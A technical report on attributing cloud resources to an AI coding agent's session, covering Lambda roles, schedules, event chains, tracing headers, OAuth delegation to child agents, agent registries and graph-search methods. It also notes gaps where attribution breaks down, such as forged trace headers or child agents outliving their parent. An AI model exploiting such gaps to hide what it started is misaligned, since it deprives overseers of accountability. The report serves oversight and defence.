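Sharing permissions between functions appears to be common. In *Permissions on the Loose*, Yeboah-Duako and Datta (2026) examined 789 open-source Lambda applications and found that 88.6% gave all their functions a single set of permissions, while 6.6% set permissions for each function separately. But the applications had only 1,293 functions between them, so at least 285 applications must have had just one function. Shared permissions would therefore confuse an investigator in fewer than 88.6% of the applications. The sample also covers only applications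 built with one deployment tool, the Serverless Framework.

The role session's name usually identifies F. detection.fyi's *AWS IAM Sensitive Operations via Lambda Execution Role*, a copy of an alert rule from the security company Elastic, tells analysts to check the function's name in the caller's identifier. F's name may also appear in the `credentialsIssuedTo` field of the entry's `inScopeOf` block.

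A company can also limit in advance which functions can create a resource. AWS's *Using source function ARN to control function access behavior* explains that the credentials Lambda gives to a function's code carry the function's full identifier, which a permissions policy can check. If the policy on a shared role lets only F create buckets, any bucket created under that role came from F's code.

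Lambda itself makes some of the calls under RF. It uses the role to read from queues and to create network interfaces for functions that connect to a private network. These calls don't carry the function's identifier. If a network interface appears under RF, the investigator should check who set F's network settings instead of searching F's code for a line that creates it.

`LambdaRole` also complicates tracing because its policy lets the functions take on any role in the customer's account. If a function took on an administrator's role before creating a bucket, the bucket's entry might not name the function, and the investigator would have to go back through the temporary key IDs.

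### When someone else changes the function

Suppose three months after the merge a developer adds a step to F that creates a second bucket, B2. B2's creation entry looks just like B's, with the same role and session name. An investigator who goes straight from F to F's own creation entry will wrongly conclude that the agent's code created B2. The investigator has to find the code that was running when B2 was created, then use the commit history to see who wrote the line that creates it.

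The opposite mistake would be just as easy to make if the agent had edited an existing function, because the creation entry would lead to whoever made the function, perhaps years earlier. In both cases, the search should start from the last change before the run.

The last recorded update may not have changed F, however. Many pipelines upload every function again on each deployment, so F could have dozens of update entries under Deploy, mostly from other people's merges. If two successive entries have the same code hash, the second deployment didn't change F's code. Different hashes are weaker evidence of a change, because a package can include file timestamps, which alter the hash even when the source is the same.

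Version numbers make this easier. By default, Lambda runs the newest code and labels it `$LATEST`, which doesn't show what that code was on a given day. If the pipeline publishes a numbered version each time, each number always refers to the same code. In AWS's sample `Invoke` entry, a user calls a function through the alias `prod`, and the `functionVersion` field shows that version 4 ran. Developers can move an alias from one version to another, so the version number is a more reliable record of which code ran.

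F's code hash also doesn't cover its layers, which are separate packages of code that several functions can load. Liu and colleagues point out that code in a layer runs automatically when the function starts, and that the layer can come from another AWS account. If F did something its own code doesn't explain, an investigator should check the settings changes for a new layer, then find out who published it. If the layer came from another account, the publisher is recorded in that account's log.

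### Whom the log names for a scheduled job

T needs an identity to call F. EventBridge Scheduler takes on an execution role to start a schedule's target, and in its troubleshooting guide AWS tells customers to check that the role trusts `scheduler.amazonaws.com`. Suppose the company already used one execution role, Timer, for all its schedules. If data events are on, each `Invoke` entry for F will show Timer as the caller. The entry won't show that Deploy created T, and if fifty schedules use Timer, it may not show which one started F.

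The scheduler counts its attempts and errors, and it can send details of failed calls to a queue if someone has set one up. A successful call may leave only a count. One fix is to put the scheduler's placeholders for the schedule's identifier and the execution ID in T's input. The scheduler fills them in on each call, and F can write them to its log.

T's `CreateSchedule` entry leads back to R1 the same way F's creation entry does. If T's entry is missing, the investigator should check the Terraform state before concluding that nobody deployed T, since AWS's *Amazon EventBridge Scheduler events* says services deliver events to CloudTrail on a best-effort basis.

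The agent could instead have written the timer as a scheduled workflow in GitHub Actions. Each run has an `actor`, but this field can mislead. GitHub's *Events that trigger workflows* says that anyone who changes the repository's default branch becomes the actor for its scheduled workflows. It also says that anyone who reactivates an inactive scheduled workflow by editing its `cron` line, which sets the times, becomes the actor for that workflow. An administrator who switches the default branch from `master` to `main` could therefore appear as the actor of a nightly job that the agent wrote.

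Scheduled workflows run on the latest commit on the default branch, so the commit hash on a run probably identifies someone's unrelated change. To find the origin, the investigator has to search the workflow file's history for the commits that added the schedule and the relevant step.

The actor also affects whether the job keeps running. In companies with managed accounts, GitHub stops running a scheduled workflow if the company deprovisions the last actor's account. Removing an employee could accidentally stop the agent's job, while ending the agent's session has no effect on it. A missing run doesn't prove that anyone intervened, though, because GitHub sometimes delays or drops scheduled runs when it is busy, and it disables scheduled workflows in public repositories after 60 days without activity.

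Forgejo, an open-source code host, instead makes a system account the trigger user of scheduled jobs, on the grounds that a timer isn't a real user (*Use action user as the trigger user of schedules (#30581)*). The record then doesn't show the job's origin, but it doesn't attribute the job to the wrong person either.

### When a file or message starts the next function

Many functions run when a file or message arrives instead of on a timer. Suppose F saves each day's export as a file in B, and the upload starts another function, G. G puts a message on a queue, and the message starts a third function, H, which creates a database table.

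With default settings, CloudTrail records that H's role created the table, but not what caused H to run. The upload (`PutObject`) and the function calls are data events, according to AWS, and CloudTrail doesn't log those by default. AWS's guide to data events also lists publishing a message through SNS, its notification service.

CloudTrail does log the setup of the connections between the parts, because setting them up is a management event. These connections are the notification settings on B, the permission that lets the storage service call G, and the event source mapping that connects the queue to H. The log entries show who set up the connections and that a file in B could lead to a table, but not that F's file started this particular run. They may be enough if F is the only program that writes to B, but the investigator needs run records if other teams also upload files there.

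The notification that G receives contains the file's name and the upload's request ID. If data events are on and G logs the request ID, the investigator can use it to find the matching `PutObject` entry, which contains F's name. Without data events, the file's name might still identify F if no other program names files that way.

Programs on AWS can also send each other events through EventBridge, which checks each event against a set of rules and passes it to the targets of the rules it matches. AWS (2026) announced in May that CloudTrail can now log calls to EventBridge's data plane, meaning activity on the event bus. EventBridge also has its own delivery logs. In a sample from AWS, the record of a failed attempt contains the rule, the role and the target function. A sample in Classmethod's *Amazon EventBridgeのログ出力機能でAPI DestinationやLambda関数の実行時エラーをログ出力できるか確認してみた* also includes an `event_id`.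 EventBridge returns this ID to the sender and includes it in the event that the target receives, so if both functions log it, the same ID appears in the sender's log, the delivery log and the receiver's log.

Lambda also offers "durable executions". AWS's list of permissions shows that authorised users can look up an execution's history afterwards. If the company had written the three steps as one durable execution, the investigator could start from that history instead of combining the logs from three functions.

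### Carrying one identifier along the chain

An event ID covers only one hop. To follow a whole chain with one value, companies use distributed tracing, in which each program passes an identifier to the next. W3C's Trace Context standard defines a header for this, which programs attach to web requests:

```
traceparent: 00-4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736-00f067aa0ba902b7-01
```

The first two digits give the format's version. The long value is the trace ID, which stays the same along the chain, and the shorter one identifies the operation that made the request. The last two digits are flags, and `01` means the caller may have recorded its part of the trace.

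OpenTelemetry, a widely used open-source toolkit, records each operation as a "span", with a start time, an end time, an ID and usually the ID of a parent span. If F called G directly, F's span would be the parent of G's.

A queue interrupts this because G never sends a request to H. G can copy `traceparent` into an attribute of the message, and H can read it when the message arrives. But Lambda often delivers messages in batches, so H might receive ten messages from ten different traces, and a span can have only one parent. OpenTelemetry therefore has span links, which connect a span to any number of others, including spans in other traces. An investigator who searches by trace ID alone can miss H's span, so the search must also follow the links. If H handles all ten messages in one span and creates one table, the links show ten possible origins. Giving each message its own span avoids this.

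The identifier can disappear in several places:

- G's code, or the library it uses, may not copy the header into the message.
- The notification for a file upload has no field for a custom header. F can save the value in the file's metadata, but G then has to fetch it.
- To save money, companies often store only a sample of their traces. The trace ID may reach H even though nobody kept F's span.
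- T has no earlier request to continue, so each day's run of F starts a new trace.

The timer matters most for tracing an agent. Even a perfect trace of B's creation begins when T fires and doesn't include S1. R1 could fix this by saving its own `traceparent` in one of F's environment variables, so that F adds a span link to R1 on every run. The next deployment would replace the value, which would ruin an origin tag but is useful here because the link then leads to the deployment whose code was running.

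Programs supply these values themselves and AWS doesn't check them, so a faulty or dishonest function can attach its work to someone else's trace.

### Systems that record everything a function does

Distributed tracing needs support from each function's code, but researchers have also built systems that watch functions from outside their code. Datta, Polinsky and colleagues (2022) built an early one, *ALASTOR*, on the open-source serverless platform OpenFaaS.

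ALASTOR works inside each function's container, the isolated environment that the function runs in. It records system calls, which are a program's requests to the operating system, such as to open a file or start a process. It also sends network traffic through a proxy that can read encrypted requests, and uses port numbers to match each request to the process that made it. From these records it builds a provenance graph for the container. A central service joins the graphs using the platform's logs of which request went to which container. Containers are often short-lived, so each one sends its remaining records before it shuts down, and the central graph keeps them.

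Datta and colleagues tested ALASTOR on Hello,Retail!, a shop application with 13 functions. A simulated attacker used one request to download a script and a second to run it and copy credit card data. The script was still there for the second request because the platform had reused the container. Epsagon, a commercial tracing tool, drew the same graph whether or not the attack took place, although its timings showed one unusually slow run. ALASTOR's graph included the script, the connection to the attacker's server and the database copy.

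ALASTOR added an average of 13.74% to response times for Hello,Retail! and 6.22% for a security-alert application. It added 99.8%, or about 1.2 seconds, for a text-analysis function that made many system calls. Storage was less of a problem, as Datta and colleagues estimated about 6.57 GB a month for 30 million requests after filtering and compression.

Container reuse also makes the graphs harder to read, because a simple graph may connect a container's hundredth result to the inputs of all the earlier requests. *DisProTrack* (Satapathy, Thakur and colleagues, 2023) used a kernel module to identify separate units of work. *ERINYES* (Xi, Wan and colleagues, 2025) divides a function's activity by incoming request. In five attack scenarios on OpenFaaS, it did this with an average accuracy of 99.6% and produced complete graphs, with a runtime overhead of 7.05%. Five scenarios are few, and the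 overhead is directly comparable with ALASTOR's only if the workloads were the same. Dividing activity by request could show which of two runs of F in the same container created B, even if both runs used the same key ID.

*vCause* (2026) lets an administrator verify the results of a causality analysis that a cloud service has run, but the analysis uses records from endpoints, not serverless functions.

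None of these systems would find the agent on its own. ALASTOR required changes to OpenFaaS that AWS's customers can't make to Lambda. Datta and colleagues also assume an attacker who can't launch new functions, but the agent's commit launched one. *Sharpening Kubernetes Audit Logs with Context Awareness* (2025) points out that ALASTOR and similar work study running programs' logs and ignore the audit logs of the orchestration layer, the software that starts and manages those programs. On such a platform, those audit logs would record F's creation. ALASTOR could show in detail how a run of F created B and started A2, but the investigator would still need F's definition record to connect that run to S1.

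## How are child agents linked to the agent that started them?

Queue Q's log entry lists A2 as the creator. A run of F started A2, and F's definition record links F to session S1. To trace Q to S1, an investigator therefore needs to link A2 to that run of F. How hard this is depends on how the child agent started, because that affects the credentials it uses and the systems that record its start.

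### Four ways to start a child agent

A parent agent can start a child inside its own process. The parent's software opens a second conversation with a language model, hands over part of the task and waits for the result. This is now a standard feature. The *Release notes for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, AWS's service for hosting agents, list a built-in tool for delegating work to subagents. AWS also warns that the default settings can change, so a company that wants to rule out child agents should specify the permitted tools itself.

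A child agent that runs in its parent's process normally uses the parent's credentials. According to AWS, an agent on a developer's machine inherits the developer's permissions, while an agent hosted on AgentCore Runtime uses one execution role for everything it does. If a child in either process created a bucket, CloudTrail would show the developer or the execution role as the creator. Only the agent software's session log could show that the child created it, and only if the software gives each child its own identifier.

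The parent can also launch the child as a separate program on the same machine, for example if Claude Code runs Codex from the command line. The child can still use the parent's credentials, but its actions may be easier to trace. Both agents set the session variables that Steele's program reads, so a command that Codex runs should inherit both agents' session identifiers unless something clears them. The identifiers would show that the two sessions are connected, but not which one started the other.

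A parent agent can also start a child by calling an agent service, which runs the child elsewhere under a different role. The service can log the parent's call, and the child's work appears under the child's role. But on AgentCore Runtime, all sessions of one agent share an execution role, so the role doesn't identify the session. *When AI Agents Call AWS, Who Does AWS Think They Are?* (Ellin, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to list storage buckets, which CloudTrail records under a name like `agentcore-bot`. Ellin's employer, Teleport, sells a way to add the user's identity. Even then, the entry would identify the user and not the parent agent, and AWS says that some of its services don't log the field for the user.

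The agent in S1 started A2 in a fourth way, through automation. It wrote code that starts an agent, and F ran that code the next day.

| How the child starts | Credentials it uses | Where its start appears |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inside the parent's process | The parent's | In the parent's session log, if the software records child agents |
| As a separate program on the same machine | Often the parent's | In the parent's session log, if the software records commands |
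| Through an agent service | Usually its own role, often shared with other sessions | In the service's log, under the parent's identity |
| Through automation | Its own, or those of the job that starts it | In the job's records, without the original agent's name |

These can also overlap. If F had run A2 inside its own process, Q's entry would list RF. That would make Q easier to trace to F, but the investigator might never learn that an agent had decided to create Q.

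### Tokens that name each agent in turn

OAuth is the usual standard for letting a program use a service on someone's behalf. The program gets a token from an authorisation server and presents it to the service. RFC 8693, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published in 2020, adds "token exchange", a way to swap one token for another. The new token can also name the program using it.

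Suppose that Dana gave the agent its task in S1, and that the agent, `export-agent`, asked a second agent, `test-agent`, to try the new code on some stored sample data. Token exchange could work like this:

1. Dana signs in, and `export-agent` receives a token whose subject, `sub`, is Dana.
2. `export-agent` sends the authorisation server this token and one that proves its own identity. The server returns a new token that still has Dana as the subject but also has an `act` (actor) claim naming `export-agent`.
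3. `export-agent` sends the new token to `test-agent` with its request.
4. `test-agent` exchanges that token in the same way, and presents the result to the storage service.

The final token would contain these claims, along with others such as an expiry time:

```
{
  "sub": "dana",
  "act": {
    "sub": "test-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "export-agent"
    }
  }
}
```

The outer `act` claim identifies the current actor, and each `act` claim nested inside it identifies an earlier one, with the earliest nested most deeply. If the storage service logs this information, a single entry shows that `export-agent` called `test-agent`, that `test-agent` read the data, and that both were working for Dana.

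RFC 8693 lets services consider only the current actor and the token's top-level claims when deciding whether to grant access. Earlier actors, which are nested in the token, are for information only. The storage service could refuse a request because `test-agent` is the current actor, but not because `export-agent` was earlier in the chain. This restriction doesn't matter much for tracing, because an investigator needs only the information.

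*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, argues that, for security, the service at the end of a chain must be able to verify the whole path back to the user. The token's nested claims, which record earlier actors, are weaker evidence than this requires. The authorisation server signs the token, so `test-agent` can't alter the history, but the storage service has to rely on the server's record of the earlier steps. The server can also leave earlier actors out.

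The names must also be specific enough to identify a single session. If a hundred sessions use the name `export-agent`, the token doesn't identify S1. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) reports that two working groups at the IETF's November 2026 meeting discussed the same problem in OAuth, whose client identifiers have blurred the difference between a piece of software and one running instance of it. For tracing, the token would need a session identifier as well as the agent's name.

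### When the token names only the user

Token exchange also allows impersonation, where the new token has Dana as its subject and no `act` claim. The storage service then can't distinguish `test-agent` from Dana, and its log contains only Dana's name. South says that services often log agents' calls this way, and recommends replacing impersonation with delegation, where the token identifies both the user and the agent.

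Delegation tokens don't help if the agent works through a website. An agent that clicks buttons in Dana's browser uses Dana's existing sign-in, so it never requests a token of its own. If it created a bucket through AWS's web console, the log entry would probably look just like one for Dana's own work.

### Where the delegation itself leaves a record

With token exchange, every agent has to get its token from the authorisation server. Investigators can therefore use that server's log to see who delegated to whom, even if the storage service logs only the current actor.

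Some newer token formats, such as Macaroons and Biscuits, let the holder make a more restricted copy for a child agent without contacting the server. This is faster and suits agents that start many short-lived children, but no central log records each handover. An investigator would need the tokens or logs from the services that received them.

South describes revoking such tokens as a largely unsolved problem, because withdrawing the parent's access does not immediately cancel the copies that its children hold. South suggests, among other measures, limiting each credential to a fixed number of operations, which restricts what a child agent can do before the cancellation reaches it.

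### Why no token leads from S1 to A2

A2's history has no point at which one program hands Dana's token to the next:

| Step | Credential in use | Whom it identifies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent pushes b1 | The agent's token | The agent, and perhaps Dana |
| A person merges b1 | That person's sign-in | The person who merges |
| R1 creates F and T | GitHub's token for the job, then Deploy | The repository and branch, then Deploy |
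| T starts F | The scheduler's execution role | That role |
| F starts A2 | A session of RF | RF |

The agent's token allowed it to push the branch, but the token isn't part of the code, and every later step starts with a new credential. If A2 then used token exchange, its token could have RF as the subject and A2 as the actor. This would connect Q to F's role, but not to Dana or S1.

R1 should not save Dana's token in F's settings for later use. The token would probably expire before the next day, and one that lasted for months would be dangerous if anyone else could read F's settings. Using her token would also misrepresent who authorised the work. Dana asked for an export, but another person approved the code, and F might keep running after both had left the company.

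South accepts that current OAuth methods work best within one organisation while the user is present, and may fall short when an agent works later or across organisations. Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) partly addresses this by letting a program ask someone for approval on another device. F could ask a person every morning before starting A2. The records would then include a human decision, but few people would read the same request carefully on the 180th morning. South also warns about this "consent fatigue".

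Another partial answer is transaction tokens, which an IETF working group has been drafting. In the 2025 drafts, these are short-lived signed tokens that programs pass along as they call one another inside an organisation. Each contains a transaction identifier that stays the same from call to call, and a related proposal adds the agent's identity. If F passed one to A2, and A2 passed it on, their calls would share an identifier. But the next day's run of F would begin a new transaction, so its identifier would lead back only to that run. Distributed tracing has the same gap, although a signed token is harder to fake than a `traceparent` header.

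### Recording a parent at the start

A simpler solution is to record a parent identifier whenever an agent starts. F knows its own request ID and can pass it to A2, whose start-up code writes it to a log next to A2's own identifier. F should also pass on an origin, meaning the commit whose code was running. If A2 then started an agent of its own, A3, the values would be:

| Value | For A2 | For A3 |
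| --- | --- | --- |
| Own identifier | A2 | A3 |
| Parent | F's run, by request ID | A2 |
| Origin | m1 | m1 |

An investigator can use the parent values to rebuild the whole tree of agents, but one missing record disconnects every agent below it. Searching for the origin, m1, finds both agents, and this kind of search still works if a record in the middle is missing. *SARC* proposes a similar "trace tree" to preserve attribution as work passes between agents. Its evaluation uses a simulated purchasing task, so it doesn't measure how often the records would be complete in a real cloud account.

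Using m1 as the origin is safer than using S1, which could become wrong if F changes. If a developer later edited F to start another agent and F still passed on S1, the new agent would appear to come from an unrelated session. R1 can avoid this by putting the current commit in F's settings on every deployment. An investigator can then use the commit history to find who wrote the line that starts the agent.

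F could also name the wrong parent, by mistake or on purpose. Steele's method of putting an agent's session into CloudTrail suggests a safer design, because an identity provider signs the token containing the session details. That token could include another claim that identifies the parent. If F had to prove its identity before requesting credentials for A2, the provider could fill in F as the parent without relying on what F reports.

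### A registry of running agents

A company could instead keep a registry in which every agent instance has an entry with its parent, owner, start time and end time. A catalogue such as AWS Agent Registry, which lets people search for agents, tools and skills by name or description, is not enough because it might have only one record for the agent that checks exports. An investigator needs a separate entry for each of the 180 times that F started it.

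South describes a draft extension to SCIM, a standard that companies use to manage staff accounts. The extension would give an agent its own account record, with owners and group memberships. Deleting the record would signal connected systems to remove the agent's access. If a company created such a record for each instance and added a field for its parent agent, it would have a usable registry.

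Registration works only if agents can't skip it. The easiest way to enforce it is to refuse credentials to unregistered agents. Red Hat's *Who really built that?* (2026) describes a similar check in SPIRE, software that issues short-lived identities to running programs. An experimental feature lets SPIRE refuse an identity to a program whose software image has no valid signature. A child agent running inside its parent's process would bypass this kind of check, because it can use the parent's credentials without requesting its own.

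Red Hat mainly proposes signing the "agent card", a document that an agent uses to introduce itself to other agents. The pipeline signs the card when it builds the agent and includes the repository, commit and workflow. A public log records the signature, so nobody can quietly change the card later. If R1 had built A2 and signed its card, an investigator could trace A2 to m1 without first identifying F.

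However, the card provides a definition link, not a delegation link, because every copy of A2 would have the same card, whoever started it. The system accepts unsigned cards, even when it rejects cards with bad signatures, so that teams can adopt it gradually. Red Hat describes the work as open-source development and doesn't offer it as a supported product.

### Where the standards and AWS stand

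South's October 2025 paper describes problems and options but isn't a standard. South expects most companies to begin with an "enhanced service account", which adds details such as the agent's model, provider and version to an ordinary program's identity. That would suit A2, which has no user session to inherit from. But those details describe only the agent itself, so a company would have to identify its parent separately.

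The IETF took up the subject at its 127th meeting, in San Francisco in November 2026, in a session called Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT). This was a "birds of a feather" session, which the IETF uses to discuss a topic and often to judge whether it needs a working group. A finished standard could easily be years away.

AWS has made more progress on agent identities, though perhaps not on parent links. AgentCore already had agent identities, built as a special kind of identity for programs. On 1 December 2026, AWS announced a broader preview, IAM for agents, which also covers sub-agents. KBY Technologies, relaying IT Pro's coverage, says the aim is to keep agents out of areas they have no right to enter.

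According to 林's report of 5 December, the identities follow SPIFFE, the open standard that SPIRE implements. The preview supports AWS's Kubernetes service and AgentCore's Runtime and Gateway. AWS Lambda isn't listed, so A2 might need to run on one of the supported services to get an identity this way. Signed tokens last up to an hour. Certificates last 12 hours by default, and administrators can shorten this to one hour. If a child's certificate remains valid after its parent stops, the child could keep working for up to 12 hours.

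林 also reports that AWS has now published documentation, which KBY was still waiting for on 2 December. Neither 林 nor KBY mentions a field that names a sub-agent's parent, or explains whether a child running inside its parent's process would get a separate identity. Without such a field, Q's entry could identify A2 more reliably than before but still not show that F started it. South also notes that SPIFFE depends on control of the infrastructure where a program runs, so it doesn't extend easily to agents that work across several companies.

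### The privacy objection

Identifying every agent could expose the people who use them. Flanagan gives the example of someone who asks an agent to find a flight that suits a medical condition, stays within a budget and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. These instructions would reveal much more than a log of the websites visited. If the agent kept the same identifier across services, those services or a data broker could combine the records into a profile of the user.

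Nested actor claims could expose more information, because they show each service the earlier agents in the chain as well as the current one. Even records kept within a company can be quite personal. Steele's sample entry contains a user's name, an agent session and a laptop's serial number, and anyone who can open the session may be able to read what the user asked for.

One reply is that a service rarely needs to know all this. Flanagan notes that an agent can show it has permission to do something without revealing who gave that permission. South suggests cryptographic methods such as zero-knowledge proofs, which can prove one fact about an agent while hiding the rest, but thinks combining them with existing identity standards and regulations is a significant challenge.

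Companies can get much of the same protection more simply by giving an agent a different random identifier for each outside service and keeping the list that connects the identifiers in their own restricted records. A service could then report a problem using its identifier, and the company could trace it to a session, but two services couldn't match their records by identifier alone. For A2, which creates a queue in the company's own account, recording the parent reveals little about anyone's private life. The privacy objection is much stronger for personal agents that deal with many unrelated services.

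## How is the full list of an agent's indirect resources computed?

A record of A2's parent supplies the last link between session S1 and queue Q. Every hop in the example now has a join key, so a program can follow the whole chain and list what came from the agent. The search is simple compared with building the provenance graph, which takes most of the work and causes most of the errors.

### From logs to a list

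1. **Collect the logs and align their clocks.** The example needs GitHub's audit log and run records, CloudTrail, F's own log and the start records of child agents. The CloudTrail entries should cover every account and every Region (a geographical group of AWS data centres). AWS describes a case where failed permission requests appeared in one US Region and unusual calls to AI models in another. To compare two clocks, find an event that both logs recorded, such as R1's request for the Deploy role.
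2. **Turn the records into nodes.** F's creation entry becomes three nodes: a call, a role session and a function. *From Agent Traces to Trust* separates artifacts, which have contents, from occurrences, which have an actor and a time interval, so converting a log always involves splitting records. Other records need merging. Two `AssumeRole` entries with the same `sharedEventID` describe one request.
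3. **Add an edge wherever a join key connects two nodes.** Store the key, the time and the kind of link with each edge, so that someone can check it later.
4. **Start from the agent's sessions.** Session identifiers are better than the agent's name, which many sessions may share.
5. **Follow the edges forwards until nothing new appears.**
6. **Drop what has been deleted.** Take deleted resources off the list but leave them in the graph. If someone deletes F, bucket B still exists, and the only path to B goes through F.
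7. **Start from the current inventory and work backwards.** The inventory is the provider's own list of what exists now. For each resource, follow the edges back to an agent session, to some other origin, or to a point where the records run out.

Working backwards is useful because a forward search doesn't show what it has missed. If nobody recorded what started A2, the forward search finds neither A2 nor Q, and its list still looks complete. The backward search from Q stops at A2, so the program can report that an agent with no known parent has created a queue. An investigator can then look for whatever was running when A2 started.

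Investigators of computer break-ins use the same two directions. They use backward analysis to find how an intruder got in and forward analysis to find what the intruder affected, according to *ProGQL* (2025), which presents a query system for such investigations.

### The descendant set

The descendant set is everything reachable from the agent's sessions by following the graph forwards. Write S for the set of sessions and E for the set of edges. The descendant set D is then the smallest set that satisfies two conditions:

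- D contains every session in S.
- If D contains u, and E has an edge from u to v, then D also contains v.

The transitive closure of E is the relation "some path leads from u to v". D consists of the sessions and everything this relation connects to them.

Following every path would include some impossible ones, such as the path from the agent's 10:00 change to a service to the job that had read the service's output at 9:00. The search can exclude such paths by keeping the earliest time at which the agent could have affected each node:

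```
reached = {s: start time of s, for each session s}
queue = all the sessions
while queue is not empty:
    x = remove the next node from queue
    for each edge from x to y, at time t:
        if t >= reached[x] and (y is new or t < reached[y]):
            reached[y] = t
            add y to queue
return every resource in reached
```

In the 9:00 example, `reached` for the service is 10:00, so the search doesn't follow the edge to the job. A node goes back into the queue if the search finds a route that reaches it at an earlier time. The loop always ends because the graph has finitely many edges and each node's time can only move earlier.

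D is still a list of candidates. The final list contains those that remain after the but-for test and the stopping rules for each purpose are applied.

### The search on the seven items

Starting from S1, the search goes through the example like this:

| Hop | Join key | New nodes | Items found so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Session identifier and session link | b1, commit c1 | 1 |
| 2 | Hash of c1 | Pull request 214 | 1 |
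| 3 | Pull request number | Merge m1 | 1 |
| 4 | Hash of m1 | Run R1 | 1 |
| 5 | Run ID in the session name | Deploy session `gha-5512-1` | 1 |
| 6 | Temporary key ID | F, RF, T | 4 |
| 7 | Function name and version in F's log | F's first run | 4 |
| 8 | Request ID for B, parent value for A2 | B, A2 | 6 |
| 9 | A2's own identity | Q | 7 |
| 10 | None | None | 7 |

A search for the agent's name would have ended after hop 1. The next four hops add nodes but none of the seven items, so the search has to continue until a hop adds no new nodes of any kind. If a program stopped as soon as a hop added no new resources, it would end at pull request 214 and report only b1.

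The table covers only F's first run. T fires again the next day and F starts another child agent, so a list that was complete on Monday may be out of date by Tuesday. Anyone cleaning up should stop T before running the search.

### Exact joins and time windows

Hop 5 works only if R1 put its run ID in the session name. If the session name is just `GitHubActions`, an investigator might instead list everything that Deploy created within ten minutes of the merge.

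Suppose Deploy created 12 resources in those ten minutes, and only F, RF and T came from R1. We can measure the result by its precision, which is the share of listed resources that belong on the list, and its recall, which is the share of resources belonging on the list that the search found.

| Method | Resources listed | From R1 | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten-minute window | 12 | 3 | 25% | 100% |
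| Run ID | 3 | 3 | 100% | 100% |

The window's perfect recall is partly luck. If R1 had spent 15 minutes on tests before it deployed anything, the same window would have contained only other teams' resources. A longer window would have included F, RF and T, but also more of the other teams' resources.

The nine wrong resources cause further errors because the search continues from each of them. If four of them are functions and each has created two buckets, the next hops add eight buckets unrelated to the agent.

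A time window is better for finding candidates. The code in m1 declares a function named `daily-export`, and probably only one of the 12 resources has that name. Comparing all 12 with m1's declarations should identify the right three, unless another team's code uses the same names. If timing is the only evidence for a link, the final list should mark that link as a guess, along with everything traced through it.

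Exact joins also tolerate clock errors. A run ID matches even if GitHub's and AWS's clocks differ by a minute, whereas a narrow time window might miss the match. The order of events still matters sometimes, such as when an investigator needs the last change to F's code before a particular run.

### What one missing link costs

If each link in a chain has the same probability p of being in the records, and the links are independent, a chain of n links survives with probability pⁿ. For five links at 0.95 each, this is

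0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77.

If the records are 95% complete at every hop, the search misses nearly a quarter of five-hop chains. Q is nine hops from S1, so the chance of finding it is 0.95⁹, or about 63%. On average, the search would find 5.1 of the seven items.

How much the search loses depends on where the missing link is. If the link between A2 and Q is missing, the search loses only Q. If the link between R1 and the Deploy session is missing, the search returns b1 and loses the other six items. *SherAgent* (2026) describes the same problem in attack investigation, where traditional methods depend on an unbroken causal chain, so missing logs leave fragments and end the search early.

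Adding a second, independent join key to a link helps more than slightly improving the first. If each key is present with probability 0.95, at least one is present with probability 0.9975. With two keys at each of the five links, the whole chain can be traced with probability 0.99. A single key per link would have to be present about 99.8% of the time to achieve the same result.

A key can also skip several hops. The hash of F's code package connects m1 directly to F through the signed build provenance, so the search can reach F even without the link from R1 to Deploy. It still needs that link, or Terraform's state, to find RF and T. Similarly, A2's start record lists m1 as its origin, so the search can go directly from m1 to A2 and then to Q.

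But real gaps are rarely independent. A workflow with a fixed session name loses the link on every run, not on one in twenty. A squash setting that discards the session link does so for every pull request in the repository. A company is therefore more likely to have some chains that nearly always survive and others that never do, and an average of 0.77 could hide this difference. It makes sense to test each type of chain with a harmless change and check whether the search finds the result.

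### When everything looks connected

A graph can also have too many edges. Suppose the graph has one node for the Deploy role instead of one for each session, and the company's pipeline runs 40 times a day, creating three resources each time. R1 leads to Deploy, and Deploy leads to everything the role creates afterwards. After 180 days, the search from S1 would return about 21,600 resources, of which R1 created three.

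Security researchers call this dependency explosion, or dependence explosion. *A Comprehensive Survey on the State-of-the-art Data Provenance Approaches for Security Enforcement* (2021) describes it in long-running processes (running programs) that handle many inputs and outputs. A log of the whole process doesn't record which input led to which output, so the graph must link every output to all the earlier inputs.

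BackTracker, an early tool for tracing break-ins that King and Chen published in 2003, starts from something suspicious, such as an altered file, and builds a graph of the files and processes that could have affected it. It reads a log of the operating system's activity backwards and checks whether each event could have affected anything already in the graph in time to matter. Suppose file X has the wrong contents at time 10. A process read file 1 at time 5, wrote to X at time 6, and read file 2 at time 7. BackTracker adds file 1 to the graph but leaves out file 2, because the process read it after writing to X.

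King and Chen tested BackTracker on three real attacks and one simulated one. In one of the real attacks, they started from an altered login program on a computer that they had left vulnerable on purpose:

| Stage | Objects | Events |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full log of 24 hours | 155,344 | 1,204,166 |
| Everything that might have affected the login program | 5,281 | 9,825 |
| After hiding files that programs read but never changed | 575 | 1,014 |
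| After the remaining filters | 24 | 28 |

Much of the noise came from files that many sessions share. Linux's command shell commonly reads a file of past commands when it starts and writes to it when it exits, so every shell session appears to depend on all the earlier ones. One researcher logged in several times during the attack, and this file was among those that connected the researcher's sessions to the intruder's. Filtering it out made the graph readable. But King and Chen warned that ignoring a file can remove a real link, and four attacks are too few to show how often that happens.

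A later version of BackTracker also followed effects forwards. In one example, which resembles schedule T, an intruder logs in and schedules a job for that night, and the job slowly scans for other vulnerable machines. The graph connects the scan to the login session in which the intruder scheduled the job.

### Splitting, ranking and filtering

Execution partitioning reduces the explosion by dividing a long-running program's activity into units. Many programs handle requests one after another in a loop. *ProPatrol* (2018) describes a system called BEEP that treats each pass through the loop as a unit, so an output depends only on the inputs in its own unit. This works well if the passes are independent, which isn't true of every program. Another system, MPI, relies on people to annotate the program's tasks.

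Other systems divide activity at a higher level. *HADES* (2024), which detects attacks on Microsoft's Active Directory account system, divides it by logon session. This reduces false links within one machine and between machines. Giving each Deploy session its own node reduces false links for a cloud role in the same way, as does separating a container's activity by request for a serverless function.

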